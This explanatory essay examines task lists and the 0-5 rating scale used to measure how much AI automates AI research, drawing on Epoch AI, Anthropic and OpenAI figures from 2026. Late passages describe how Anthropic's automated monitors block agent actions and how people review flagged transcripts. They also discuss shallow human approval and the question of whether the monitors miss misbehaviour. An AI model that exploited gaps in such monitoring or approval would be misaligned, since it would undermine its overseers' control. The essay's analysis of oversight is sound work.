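An interview system collected 2,726 task descriptions from 132 workers in six occupations, including software engineering. The researchers condensed these into 202 task statements, all of which O\*NET's analysts accepted. Another 318 workers then rated the statements for relevance and importance. According to EconoTimes' *Worker Interviews Add 79 Tasks Missing From O\*NET Database* (2026), 79 of the statements had no equivalent in O\*NET, which listed 118 tasks for the same occupations. Another 58 statements refined tasks already in O\*NET.

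The researchers compared the two lists using accounts from workers whose interviews had not been used to build TaskNet. TaskNet covered 89% of the tasks these workers reported, while O\*NET covered 79%. O\*NET therefore missed about a fifth of the reported tasks, a sizeable gap but smaller than the 79 missing tasks might suggest. TaskNet needed 71% more statements to gain ten percentage points, so many of the missing tasks are probably fairly uncommon.

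TaskNet's advantage may partly reflect the test, since the accounts came from the same kind of source as TaskNet's list. On job advertisements, a more neutral comparison, TaskNet did only slightly better. It matched 72.5% of the activities, and O\*NET matched 70.2%. About a quarter of O\*NET's tasks had no match in TaskNet. Some of these may be out of date, but a couple of dozen interviews per occupation probably also miss some tasks.

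Adding the missing tasks raised some estimates of AI exposure and lowered others. Nordqvist (2026), in *Worker interviews uncover job tasks missing from standard occupation lists*, cautions that the results cover only six occupations and may not hold for others. Still, because the estimates moved in both directions, researchers can't apply a uniform correction to incomplete lists. They have to complete a list to learn whether it overstated or understated exposure.

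AI also changes the tasks. EconoTimes reports that the company Mercor attributed five of the new or altered tasks to AI adoption. These include designing prompts and evaluating AI systems in software engineering, and checking AI-generated legal material. When AI takes over one task, people may get another, such as checking the result. A fixed list would include the automated task but not the new one, making automation look more complete than it is.

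### Which tasks do benchmarks cover?

Epoch AI hopes that a task list will show which parts of a job a benchmark covers. Mercor tried this with O\*NET in October 2026, in *A benchmark map of the US economy*. It found that 29 benchmarks cover 924 of the 18,797 tasks, or about 5%, and that only 208 of the 923 occupations have any task with at least five test prompts. Mercor sells expert-made training data and tests to AI developers, so it benefits if developers conclude that existing tests are inadequate.

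The 5% depends heavily on which benchmarks are counted and whether coverage is measured in tasks or in broader work activities. Mercor counted only public benchmarks that test AI agents and are not yet saturated. Another analysis, which DeepLearning.AI's newsletter describes in *Toward agent benchmarks that reflect human work*, found that a set of benchmarks together covered 56.5% of work activities. Many occupations share the same work activities, so a test of data analysis might cover an activity that people do in dozens of jobs but match only a few of the specific tasks in O\*NET.

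*AI Agents for Human Work*, an academic paper, reports that agent benchmarks concentrate on programming, although 92.4% of employment lies elsewhere. On Mercor's map, 29 of the 36 computer and mathematical occupations have some coverage, compared with 15 of 60 in science. But the map counts an occupation as covered if benchmarks test just one of its tasks, and some tasks are as broad as "develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", so a few coding problems could be enough. The map is useful for finding occupations that nobody tests, but much less useful for judging how thoroughly the others are tested.

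### What a narrower list would fix

A list for AI research alone can be far more specific than O\*NET. Epoch AI's list, for example, has a separate group of tasks for monitoring training runs. A short list is also easier to keep up to date. One small team can rate sixty tasks again in a few days, whereas O\*NET has to cover the whole economy. But the O\*NET centre collects data continuously as part of a government programme, while Epoch AI's list will stay current only as long as someone maintains it.

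Epoch AI's list is more detailed than O\*NET's but could well be less complete, because Epoch AI drew it up without surveying the people who do the work. O\*NET does survey workers, and it still missed about a fifth of what TaskNet's interviewees reported. TaskNet used an average of 22 interviews per occupation, so a similar check with AI researchers would be quite cheap if their companies allowed them to take part.

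Not using O\*NET's categories also has a disadvantage. Researchers who use them can connect their results to wages and employment, and compare occupations such as lawyers and programmers. Epoch AI's list lacks these connections, so it could help show whether AI is taking over more of AI research, but not whether AI research is being automated faster than, say, accounting. The tradeoff is worthwhile for anyone mainly interested in an intelligence explosion.

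Putka and colleagues argue that research on AI and work has largely ignored almost a century of research on job performance. Besides completing tasks, doing a job well involves adapting when circumstances change and what psychologists call contextual performance, such as helping colleagues. Studies that count only tasks, however detailed their lists, may therefore overstate AI's effect on an occupation. Putka and colleagues propose that O\*NET publish up to 16 separate indices of AI's impact, some of them for contextual performance.

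It is unclear how much this matters for AI research. If people and AI systems work side by side, an AI that completes every listed task but never warns a colleague about a flawed experiment is a worse researcher than its ratings suggest. If AI systems did all the work, much of the cooperation that people need might disappear or take a different form. Epoch AI acknowledges a more general version of this problem. Future AI systems might make progress in ways that don't resemble human research, in which case a list based on how people work now "would completely miss the action".

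Anyone using a task list to measure automation also has to decide how much each task should count. Anthropic's recent study of scientific research, which covers 207,049 Claude sessions, shows how much this choice can affect the result. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026), data analysis accounted for 33.7% of the sessions but an estimated 27.6% of researchers' time. Scientists considered coming up with ideas and gathering data more important to their results. If AI took over data analysis entirely, it would automate about a quarter of the work measured by time, and a smaller share measured by importance to the results. O\*NET has ratings of importance and frequency that can be used as weights. Epoch AI's essay proposes no weights, and without them, writing up a result counts as much as deciding what to study.

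## What tasks are on Epoch's list, and how were they chosen?

Epoch AI's list has six categories, each divided into several subcategories of specific tasks, with an average of about ten tasks per category. Each task has a rating, a description, and concrete examples. The essay shows only part of the list, and the rest is in a companion document.

Envisioning's *O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a glossary entry on the proposal, lists the categories as Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate. "Run" is also the fourth category in the essay. Going by the names, the project to train a model on its own mistakes would pass through all six. Researchers would decide whether the idea deserves computing power, design a fair comparison with the old method, build the code, run the training, analyze whether a higher score is real, and communicate the result to whoever plans the next large model.

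Each category has its own inputs and outputs. For Run, Epoch's example of an input is a benchmark with the software and infrastructure it needs, and the output is a set of final results. Writing the benchmark therefore belongs to an earlier category, and interpreting the results belongs to a later one. Clear inputs and outputs also make the work easier to test, because an evaluator can give an AI system the input and judge the output.

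### What "Run" covers

Run includes both carrying out training runs and deploying finished models to the public. The authors divide it into three subcategories.

The first is monitoring runs. People watch training and evaluation runs in progress and fix problems as they appear. In the example project, the model's score might suddenly start to fall halfway through training. Someone has to notice, work out what went wrong and perhaps restart from a copy of the model saved before the problem began.

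Hardware infrastructure operations means looking after the large clusters of chips that the runs take place on. This involves keeping a cluster working and busy, and restoring it quickly after a failure. A faulty machine can halt a run that depends on many others, and idle chips cost money without producing results.

Inference reliability engineering means keeping the service that answers users' requests to deployed models stable and fast, and restoring it when it breaks down.

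This last kind of work may not count as AI R&D, because keeping a service online for customers doesn't improve the next model. One reason to include it is that the AI agents doing research inside a company also need a reliable service to run on. But if AI took over the customer side completely, the share of automated tasks on the list would rise with little effect on the pace of research. Forecasters who care mainly about an intelligence explosion might reasonably leave this work out.

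### Where the tasks came from

Denain, Kwon and Ho mention only a literature review and their own brainstorming as sources for the tasks, although Envisioning states that they drew on interviews with AI researchers. The confusion may come from the earlier work that inspired the six categories. That work probably includes *Automation of AI R&D* (2024), for which David Owen of Epoch AI interviewed eight AI researchers. Denain, Kwon and Ho also thank Owen for feedback on their essay.

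Owen spoke to each researcher for an hour. He first asked them to describe a typical day, their main tasks and what AI might automate within five years. He then presented two test tasks for AI systems and asked how much of their work an AI would take over if it could do such tasks. In one, the AI had to change how a language model processes text, retrain it and measure the effect. In the other, it had to fix a timing error in code that runs on graphics chips. Owen then looked for themes in the answers that several people had raised.

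Three of the eight worked, or had recently worked, at large industry labs. Two worked on open-source projects, two were graduate students and one was at a start-up. Only four had helped develop large language models at a frontier company or for a leading open-source project, so half the group had no direct experience of the work Epoch AI's list is meant to describe.

The participants described research as a loop of hypotheses, experiments and results, often with smaller loops inside it. For example, a researcher testing a new model design gets a strange result, forms a hypothesis about the cause and sets up another experiment to check it. Owen sorted the work into six areas and judged from the interviews how easily AI could automate most of it. The table matches these areas to Epoch AI's categories by name only.

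| Owen's area | Kind of work | Ease of automation, as of 2024 | Closest category on Epoch AI's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creating hypotheses | High-level planning | Harder | Decide |
| Creating hypotheses | Detailed planning | Unclear | Decide or Design |
| Designing experiments | Writing a first version of the code | Easier | Build |
| Designing experiments | Making existing code more efficient | Unclear | Build |
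| Designing experiments | Debugging | Easier | Build |
| Running experiments | Organizing training across many machines | Unclear | Run |
| Running experiments | Monitoring training runs | Easier | Run |
| Analyzing results | Interpreting results and finding causes | Harder | Analyze |
| Communication | Messages, meetings, papers | Not rated | Communicate |
| Studying other work | Reading papers and code | Not rated | None obvious |

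The tasks on such a list depend on whom the researcher asks. Only two of Owen's participants described running experiments as substantial work in its own right, and one of them kept a large spreadsheet of planned experiments and when each was due to run. People who worked on small experiments barely mentioned this kind of work. Another participant said that much of their job was dealing with problems in large computing clusters, which a typical research paper would leave out. A list based only on academic papers and interviews with academics could therefore have missed most of Run, one of Epoch AI's six categories.

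Owen's best-known finding is that engineering and debugging appear to take more of researchers' time than planning and choosing ideas. Six of the eight participants stressed that planning and choosing ideas are extremely important, and one explained that an uninteresting topic makes the whole project uninteresting. Yet their descriptions suggested that this work takes up little time of its own. All eight said that engineering and debugging were important and took a long time. One had spent at least a month implementing variants of a single technique, and another guessed that debugging, broadly defined, took about 70% of coding time.

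Owen did not measure anyone's hours, and he notes that planning is hard to separate from reading and from designing experiments. A researcher may also have an important idea while fixing a bug. The broad contrast is still believable, since researchers in quite different jobs all described engineering as slow. Owen suggested recording researchers' screens to measure how they spend their time.

### What has changed since 2024

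The participants disagreed about how quickly AI would take over their work. *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) reports that two of them expected AI agents to write code and run experiments from a plain-language description within five years. Four expected better assistants but little full automation. The other two expected only modest help, and one of them called a productivity gain of 20–50% an extremely optimistic upper bound.

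Two years later, the optimists look closest to the truth, at least at Anthropic, where Claude can already carry out well-specified experiments. The company's research staff estimated that their output had increased fourfold. Even if that estimate is twice the true figure, the gain would be 100%, double the supposed upper bound. These are one company's figures about its own work, and other companies may be further behind. All eight participants were right that engineering would be automated first.

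Engineering therefore probably takes up less of a researcher's week at such a company than it did in 2024. Suppose a researcher used to spend 28 hours a week on engineering, eight on analysis and four on planning. If AI takes over 24 of the engineering hours, planning rises from 10% to 25% of the researcher's work, although it still takes four hours.

New work has filled some of the time saved. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026, AI agents working interactively with staff put in six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. They have turned instead to "meta-work", the study's term for monitoring the agents' output and building tools that show what the agents are doing. Managers now look more for judgment and autonomy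 in new hires, and less for technical expertise. In a separate study, Anthropic found that its engineers were taking on jobs they had previously neglected and work outside their usual expertise.

Nobody in Owen's interviews listed supervising AI agents as part of the job, because in 2024 it hardly was. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) draws on newer interviews with 25 leading researchers, including people from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. That group is larger and closer to the frontier, but the interviews took place in August and September 2025, about a year before agents at Anthropic reached six hours to one.

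### When to split a task

Epoch divided a task whenever AI would plausibly automate its parts at very different times. Debugging shows why this is sensible. Three of Owen's participants said that a bug that produces an error message may be much easier to fix than one where the program runs normally but gives the wrong answer. AI might handle the first kind reliably years before the second, so a single rating for "debugging" would fall between the two and describe neither accurately.

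This rule requires guessing in advance how automation will unfold. If the guess is wrong, a task may get stuck at a middling rating because AI does half of it perfectly and the other half not at all. The task can be split later, but the new ratings won't be comparable with the old ones, and any trend line will have a break, unless someone also rates earlier AI systems on the new tasks.

The authors also went into more detail on tasks that need research taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a particular recipe for post-training (the further training a model gets after its initial training on large amounts of data). They did this because people disagree about taste, and a more detailed list could make the disagreement clearer. One forecaster might use "taste" to mean predicting which of two ideas will score better on a benchmark, which AI can sometimes do better than experts, while another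 might mean choosing a company's research direction for the next year. They could then appear to disagree about AI even if they agree about each task.

Describing taste in more detail also changes the share of tasks that count as automated. If AI has automated thirty of the sixty tasks on a list, the share is 50%. Splitting five unautomated taste tasks into three narrower ones each, all still unautomated, would lengthen the list to seventy tasks and lower the share to 43%, even though AI's capabilities hadn't changed. The share at any one time therefore means little by itself. Changes in it over time are more informative, provided that the list stays the same.

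The authors considered organizing the list by the usual stages of model development instead, which are pre-training (the initial training), post-training and inference. They decided against this because some tasks, such as writing code for experiments, would appear under several stages. Others would not fit any stage well, partly because real training is more complicated than the usual division suggests. They add that the approach might still be workable.

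AI may do the same task better in some stages than in others, so repeating it under several stages would not necessarily be a waste. One of Owen's participants pointed out that frontier research involves methods that have never worked on small models and only succeed at very large scale, so there are few earlier examples for AI to learn from. An AI system might then write excellent code for a small post-training experiment but poor code for a huge pre-training run. Under the list's rule, these should be separate tasks if AI is likely to master them at very different times. Sorting by research activity still seems better for the list as a whole, because most forecasters want to know whether AI can do the thinking as well as the coding, and a list organized by stage would spread the answer across three headings.

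### Gaps and overlaps

The list probably has gaps. Among the authors' published biographies, only Kwon's mentions work on language models, at LG AI Research, and people brainstorming are unlikely to think of tasks that none of them has ever done. A literature review is also unlikely to find tasks that never get into papers. One of Owen's participants, for example, described working out how a chip's hardware must be designed in order to write faster code for it.

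Epoch AI's list may have one gap compared with Owen's six areas. It has no separate category for studying other people's work, which seven of Owen's eight participants mentioned. This could easily be a task within Decide or Design, so the two lists may differ only in how they group tasks.

Supervising AI agents is harder to place on the list. Epoch AI's ratings account for supervision within each task, since a 4 means AI does most of the work while a person oversees it. But if every task reached 4, people at the company would do almost nothing except supervise, and the ratings would not show how many hours that took or whether AI was starting to do the supervising. A separate set of tasks for overseeing agents would help measure both.

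One reader, commenting on Redwood Research's blog, went further and called the fraction of work done by AI a "relatively useless" measure, because having AI changes what work a company does. This seems too strong, since AI taking over forty of the sixty tasks that people did in June 2026 would be a large and informative change, whatever those people do next. The reader is right in a narrower sense, though, because the forty tasks are two thirds of the old list but may be a much smaller or larger share of what the company does by then.

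The list probably has overlaps too, as Epoch implies by saying that later versions should be "more mutually exclusive". If a machine fails in the middle of a training run, restarting the run is part of monitoring runs, and getting the machine working again is part of hardware infrastructure operations, but finding out what happened could belong to either. Owen's workflow has the same difficulty, since he puts detecting cluster problems under monitoring but investigating hardware problems under organizing the training.

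Overlap does limited harm to the ratings because, at worst, some work counts twice. It would cause more trouble if companies used the list to sort records of how their staff use AI, which is one of its proposed uses. Each record would have to be assigned to a task, and two companies that classified the same activity differently would appear to be using AI for different things. Written rules for borderline cases would solve most of this problem.

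### If AI doesn't work like a human researcher

Epoch AI started from the tasks that people do now, and it concedes that the list would at least need revising if future AI systems made progress in other ways.

Epoch gives the example of memos, which human researchers write to summarize what they have learned. AI systems may have other ways of passing on results to each other. Someone rating the memo task could then give it a 0 because AI writes no memos, or a 5 because humans no longer write them either. With enough tasks like this, research could be fully automated while the ratings showed it as only half automated.

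Some apparent obstacles to automation might also disappear. Two of Owen's participants doubted that having AI write all the code would help much, because researchers need to know the details to interpret the results. One said that writing the code yourself, and seeing every decision you have to make, is part of doing good research. This objection is strong when AI writes the code and a person interprets the results, but much weaker if the same AI system does both.

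AI systems might need less research taste than people do. Taste is valuable partly because researchers have time to try only a few of their ideas. If AI labour is cheap, a company could test hundreds of mediocre ideas on small models and keep whatever works. But the experiments still use computing power, and small tests don't help with methods that only work at large scale. Someone or something still has to judge which of those methods are worth an expensive run.

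This objection has limited force for now. AI agents at frontier companies work on code that people also use, within projects that people chose, and they report to people who have to understand the results. While that remains true, their work is likely to look familiar. The problem would grow as people withdrew from the process, so the list could become least reliable close to full automation, when forecasters need it most. Some categories would probably last longer than others. Any method of developing AI on computers will involve running programs and maintaining chips, whereas much of the Communicate category exists only because humans have to keep each other informed.

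If AI did start to advance by other routes, one sign would be new models improving faster while the ratings barely changed. Forecasters would then need to check whether the improvement came from extra computing power or from AI contributing through work that isn't on the list.

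## How does the 0 to 5 automation rating work?

Denain, Kwon and Ho rated each task on their list from 0 to 5 for how far AI automates it. A 2026 report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, compares the scale to the levels for self-driving cars.

One example is the job of watching a training run for failures. Axolotl's *Training Stability & Debugging*, a guide for users of a fine-tuning tool, recommends tracking at least four numbers during an ordinary run: the model's error on its training data, its error on data held back for testing, the learning rate (how large a step each update takes) and the gradient norm (how strongly the latest data push the model to change). The guide treats a gradient norm between 0.1 and 10 as healthy and a spike above 100 as a sign of instability.

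Other failures are less obvious. Microsoft (2026) warns that when AI agents are trained with reinforcement learning, problems often build up unnoticed until few ways to recover are left. Whoever monitors the run therefore has to notice slow changes as well as sudden ones.

The table gives the six levels in slightly shortened form, with an invented example of each.

| Level | Epoch AI's definition | Watching a training run |
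|---|---|---|
| 0, not used | AI adds nothing | Engineers watch the charts and take turns on call at night |
| 1, marginal | AI is occasionally convenient, but people work as before | An engineer asks a chatbot what an unfamiliar error message means |
| 2, assists | AI speeds up or improves parts of the task; a person mostly drives and reviews everything | AI summarizes the night's logs each morning, and an engineer checks the charts and investigates anything odd |
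| 3, collaborates | AI does large chunks under close direction; a person makes the decisions and puts the pieces together | AI watches the run and raises the alarm, then tests the causes an engineer suggests; the engineer chooses the fix |
| 4, leads | AI completes most of the task from a high-level request; a person supervises, corrects and approves | Asked to keep the run healthy, AI finds a fault, diagnoses it and prepares a restart, which an engineer approves |
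| 5, autonomous | AI works end to end with little or no human involvement | AI restarts the run itself, and engineers read about it later, if at all |

The scale covers only what AI does. A simple program that sends an alert when the gradient norm passes 100 automates part of the job, but the task could still rate 0 because the program contains no AI.

The definitions also don't cover how well AI does the work. An AI that watched runs alone and missed half the failures would fit the wording of level 5, although no sensible company would use it that way. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of such checks, and whether a rate like that is good enough for level 4 depends on how much harm a missed failure would do. A company might accept the risk on a small experiment but not on its largest run, so it could rate the same AI 4 for the first and 2 for the second.

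### From collaborating to leading

The step from 3 to 4 matters most because it changes who decides what to do next. Suppose the model's error starts rising. At level 3, the AI reports the problem and waits for an engineer, who suggests causes for it to check one at a time, reads each result and then picks a fix. At level 4, the AI checks the possible causes unprompted and gives the engineer a diagnosis and a proposed restart.

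An observer would see a human give a series of instructions at level 3, and little more than a request and an approval at level 4. The number of instructions is only a rough guide, because a single prompt that spells out every step still counts as close direction.

An engineer who has to direct every step can look after one or two runs, while one who only approves restarts might manage ten. The AI already spends much of its time waiting for people. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, cites an Anthropic estimate that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time idle until a person responds.

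*Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) describes the step as a risk because AI that leads makes more consequential decisions, such as the direction of research. That is true only of some tasks. An AI that leads the monitoring of training runs decides when a run needs restarting, but not what the company studies.

Pistillo and colleagues also read too much into the level when they take the growing share of AI-led work at Anthropic to mean that AI is increasingly making decisions about safety and deployment. They say elsewhere in their report that people still make the consequential go/no-go decisions. Anyone worried about AI taking control of research should therefore ask which tasks have reached level 4, as well as how many.

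Levels 4 and 5 can be hard to tell apart from outside. At level 4, a person approves the results, but approval means little if that person doesn't understand them. Pistillo and colleagues quote one AI company admitting that "teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand". If an engineer approves every restart within seconds, the task is close to level 5, whatever the company's procedures require.

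A rating can also understate what AI can do. Pistillo and colleagues distinguish an AI's capability from its authority, meaning what the company allows it to do. A company might insist that engineers direct every repair to an expensive run even though its AI could handle the repairs alone. The task would rate 3 based on how people work and 4 or 5 based on what the AI can do. Epoch AI rates how much "current AIs automate each task", which could refer to either current practice or capability. Raters should choose one meaning or give two ratings, because otherwise a change in company policy could look like a change in what AI can do.

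### Who set the first ratings

Denain, Kwon and Ho set the ratings by their own judgment. They say this is subjective and see a lot of room for better methods, such as benchmarks that companies run internally. Epoch AI doesn't train frontier models, so its researchers have to rely on published evidence and what people in the industry tell them. That should work fairly well for coding, which companies and outside evaluators have studied closely, but much less evidence is available for jobs like keeping a large cluster of chips running.

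The ratings describe the AI models of June 2026 and are already out of date. If METR's time horizon has kept doubling every 3.6 months, it has roughly tripled since then. A task can stay at 3 while AI gets much better at it, so the ratings may not all need to go up. But a forecaster who treats the June ratings as current will probably underestimate how much AI does now.

### Why the average misleads

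Automation ratings are ordinal, so a task rated 4 is more automated than one rated 2, but not necessarily twice as automated, and the steps between ratings aren't necessarily equal. For the task of watching a run, moving from 1 to 2 might take an afternoon if someone connects a language model to the logs. Moving from 4 to 5 means trusting AI with a very expensive run without human supervision.

The lower levels mainly concern how useful AI is, while the upper ones concern how much people still have to do. Averaging the ratings treats every step between levels as the same size, so it can hide large differences. The table shows this with invented ratings for five tasks at two companies.

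| Task | Share of researchers' time | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 40% | 4 | 3 |
| Debugging | 30% | 4 | 3 |
| Interpreting results | 15% | 2 | 2 |
| Designing experiments | 10% | 1 | 2 |
| Choosing ideas | 5% | 1 | 2 |
| **Average rating** | | **2.4** | **2.4** |

The companies have the same average, but AI leads on two tasks at Company A and on none at Company B.

Giving the levels more realistic values doesn't solve the problem, because nobody knows the right ones. Suppose someone guesses that AI does 0, 2, 10, 50, 90 and 100% of the work at levels 0 to 5. Company A then averages 39% and Company B 26%. If the guess is 0, 20, 50, 70, 80 and 100% instead, Company A averages 50% and Company B 58%. Both guesses keep the levels in order, but which company appears to have automated more depends on the guess.

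Reporting the share of tasks at or above each level is better. Company A has 40% of its tasks at 4 or above, but another 40% only at 1. At Company B, every task is at 2 or above, but none has reached 4. IT之家 also reports Anthropic's results for its own research as shares of the work at particular levels.

Studies of the wider economy have a similar problem. Gao and Huang (2026) object that these studies usually give each occupation an average exposure score between 0 and 1, which assumes without testing that exposure varies smoothly. Gao and Huang used language models, calibrated by 31 experts, to split 1,961 O\*NET work activities into 15,817 much smaller actions. They found that the scores formed two clusters instead of a smooth range. Physical work with tools averaged 0.05, and planning and design averaged 0.50. A job split equally between the two would score about 0.28, which describes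 neither half well.

### Counting tasks or counting hours

At Company A, AI leads on two of five tasks, or 40%, but those two tasks accounted for 70% of researchers' time. The share of tasks measures how many kinds of work AI has taken on, and so how many are left before full automation. The share of time measures how much of researchers' former workload those tasks made up. Neither measures how much faster the research goes, which depends on the tasks that remain.

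Splitting unautomated tasks lowers the share of tasks that AI has automated, and splitting automated ones raises it. Suppose Company A splits "writing code" into code for training, code for testing and code for preparing data, all rated 4. AI then leads on four of seven tasks, so the share rises from 40% to 57% although nobody works differently. The average rating also rises, from 2.4 to 2.9. The share of time stays at 70%, because the three new tasks together take the same 40% of researchers' time as the old one.

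Epoch AI's rule for when to split a task limits this problem within its own list, but not between lists. According to IT之家, Anthropic sorted about 15,000 tasks from its internal records into 542 groups at several levels of detail, with 378 at the finest level. The finest level has about six times as many groups as Epoch AI's list has tasks, so the two lists would probably give different shares of automated tasks for the same company on the same day.

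Weighting by time has its own problem, because people spend fewer hours on the tasks that AI takes over. If Company A's researchers needed only a tenth as many hours for writing code and debugging, and worked as long as before on everything else, those two tasks would fall from 70% of their time to 19%. Measured by current hours, the company would then seem much less automated than before, because AI had cut the time those tasks take.

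The solution is to use hours from a fixed starting date, just as statisticians measure inflation by tracking the price of a fixed basket of goods. Company A would still report 70%. The basket would need occasional updates as new work appeared, and ideally the company would publish figures for both the old and new baskets in the year of the change. The company would also need to know how its researchers spent their time at the start, which few companies seem to have recorded.

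### How to make the ratings reliable

Only three people produced the first ratings, so more people should rate the tasks, without seeing each other's answers. The raters should include people who do the work at several companies. They should also include both newcomers and veterans, whose answers differed in Anthropic's survey.

The raters should also publish how often they agree on individual tasks, because they can report the same total while disagreeing about which tasks AI leads. Suppose two people rate sixty tasks and each puts 24 at level 4 or above, but only 16 of those tasks are on both lists. Both would report that AI leads on 40% of the tasks, but they would agree about whether AI leads on only 44 of the sixty, or 73%. Two people choosing 24 tasks each at random would agree on about 52%.

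Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, corrects for chance agreement. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which here gives (73 − 52)/(100 − 52), or about 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. At 0.44, the overall share of tasks AI leads on might still be roughly right, but the ratings would be a poor guide to which tasks those are.

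Some versions of kappa penalize a disagreement between 0 and 5 more heavily than one between 3 and 4. That makes sense for the scale as a whole, but the share of tasks that AI leads depends on the boundary between 3 and 4, so raters should report their agreement on that boundary separately.

Epoch AI's companion document has examples for each level. The most useful additions would be fixed examples of borderline cases, where reasonable people disagree about the rating. For instance, an AI might restart a failed run after ten minutes unless an engineer objects. Raters could call this level 4 if engineers regularly look at the proposed restart, and level 5 if they usually miss it. It hardly matters which rule the raters choose, as long as they write it down and apply it consistently.

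Epoch AI plans to rate the tasks again as AI improves, and each rating should include its date and the names of the models it covers. Putka and colleagues also plan reliability checks and regular updates for AI ratings in O\*NET.

Raters' standards may also drift. Someone who has worked with capable agents for two years may rate as "assists" what would have counted as "leads" in 2026. To check for this, raters could score a few detailed records of work from June 2026 alongside new ones, without knowing which are which. If the old records got lower ratings than before, the standards would have changed.

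AI could make frequent re-rating much cheaper. In *An Artificial Intelligence-Based Process for Content Tagging References*, McKay, Putka and Lewis (2026) had a language model sort the publications on O\*NET's reference list by topic. Using refined category definitions and a consensus across several runs, they got consistent results that were close to experts' judgments. Rating automation is harder because it requires knowing what people did and what they left to AI, and repeated runs won't correct a mistake that the model makes every time.

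Anthropic already uses a separate Claude model to rate how far Claude automates its research. In *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, a Korean summary of the method, Park (2026) notes that outsiders could verify the results only with a common method and a third party or another company's model to check the AI judge. Another company's model would be less likely to share Claude's blind spots, but models from different companies can make the same mistakes, so people would still need to rate a sample of the same tasks.

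## What did AI companies find when they measured their own research?

In September 2026, two AI companies published figures on how their own researchers use AI. Anthropic rated its own list of tasks on Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5. OpenAI sorted its researchers' use of AI agents into Epoch AI's six categories but gave no ratings. Neither company rated the tasks on Epoch AI's list, so their figures are not directly comparable with the June ratings or with each other.

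### Anthropic's automation index

On 17 September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI R&D Claude performs. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026 and that more than 90% was at "collaborates" or higher. None of it reached level 5, so nearly two thirds was at level 3 ("collaborates"), where people still make the decisions.

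In February, Claude had led less than 1% of the work, according to IT之家. The index changes only when a task crosses from one level to the next, so a rise this steep may not reflect a leap in ability. If each new model needed slightly less direction than the one before, the share of tasks at level 4 might stay near zero for months, and then many tasks could reach it at about the same time. Because so much of the work is now one step below "leads", the share could keep rising quickly even if Claude improved no faster than before.

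For the same reason, the 26% depends a lot on how strictly the rater separates level 3 from level 4. The share would be about 32% if one in ten of the level 3 tasks belonged at level 4, and about 20% if a quarter of the level 4 tasks belonged at level 3. Neither error would explain the rise since February if the rater applied the same standard to both months.

Claude models did the rating from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents. This method has an advantage over asking people because it relies on records of what happened instead of impressions. But the records probably overrepresent the work that AI does, because AI agents log everything they do, while two researchers who decide on the next experiment over lunch leave no record.

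It is also unclear what the 26% measures. IT之家 and Bodkin and colleagues both call it a share of "work", which could mean categories, individual tasks or hours. Claude led about 98 of Anthropic's 378 narrowest categories if each counts equally, but might have led only a dozen large ones if they are weighted by hours.

The 26% total doesn't show which kinds of work Claude leads, either. If Claude led most of the debugging and none of the decisions about what to study, the figure would confirm what researchers told Owen to expect in 2024. If Claude already led a quarter of those decisions, Anthropic would be much closer to automating its research than most people think.

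Anthropic published two other measurements with the index, one of which concerns the monitoring of AI agents. The Korean summary *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* reports that about 30,000 agents were active at once on a single internal platform. Automated monitors covered all agent activity in August and blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion decisions, or over 20,000. IT之家 adds that a slower check flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review the 50 or so with the highest priority. The low blocking rate could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitors miss a lot. To tell which, someone would have to test the monitors on known misbehaviour.

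The other measurement is of computing power. In one week of July, safety research used 6% of the computing power that Anthropic devoted to AI R&D, but 12% of what it devoted to R&D led by AI. Measured by computing power, then, AI led about twice as large a share of safety research as of AI R&D overall. This is mildly reassuring for anyone who fears that companies will automate capabilities research first. But a single large training run could change a week's result, and safety research usually needs less computing power than training frontier models, so its share of research effort is probably higher than 6%.

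### How OpenAI's researchers use agents

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) came out eleven days before Anthropic's figures. Fortune (2026) called it "an unusually granular picture" of how far automation had gone inside one of the leading companies.

At the start of the year, the median researcher at OpenAI made modest use of coding agents. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth a day at OpenAI's customer prices, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000. Until June, the agents ran for fewer total hours than the research staff worked. By mid-August, the agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked.

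A day of an agent's work isn't equivalent to a day of human research, however, because an agent may finish in ten minutes what would take a person all day, or spend all night on an approach that fails. The six-to-one ratio that Wilmers and colleagues found at Anthropic is about twice OpenAI's, but it covers the whole company, including sales staff, and counts only agents that work interactively with people. OpenAI's ratio covers its research organisation. Comparing the two therefore doesn't show which company has automated more of its research.

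Agents may also spend some of their time waiting. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'*, reports that 80% of the delays in Claude sessions at Anthropic come from agents waiting for people. The report from Apollo Research makes a much stronger claim, that sessions are idle 80% of the time. If a ten-hour session included one hour of delays, the first claim would mean that agents waited 48 minutes for people, while the second would mean that any ten-hour session was idle for eight hours.

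OpenAI also sorted the agents' work into Epoch AI's categories, measuring it in tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write. Every category grew between January and August. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January, but technical help and the monitoring of training runs also grew markedly. High-level planning remained "a minimal fraction" of what the agents wrote.

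In the project to train a model on its own mistakes, an agent at OpenAI would probably write the training code, help debug it and monitor the run, but the researcher would still have chosen the idea.

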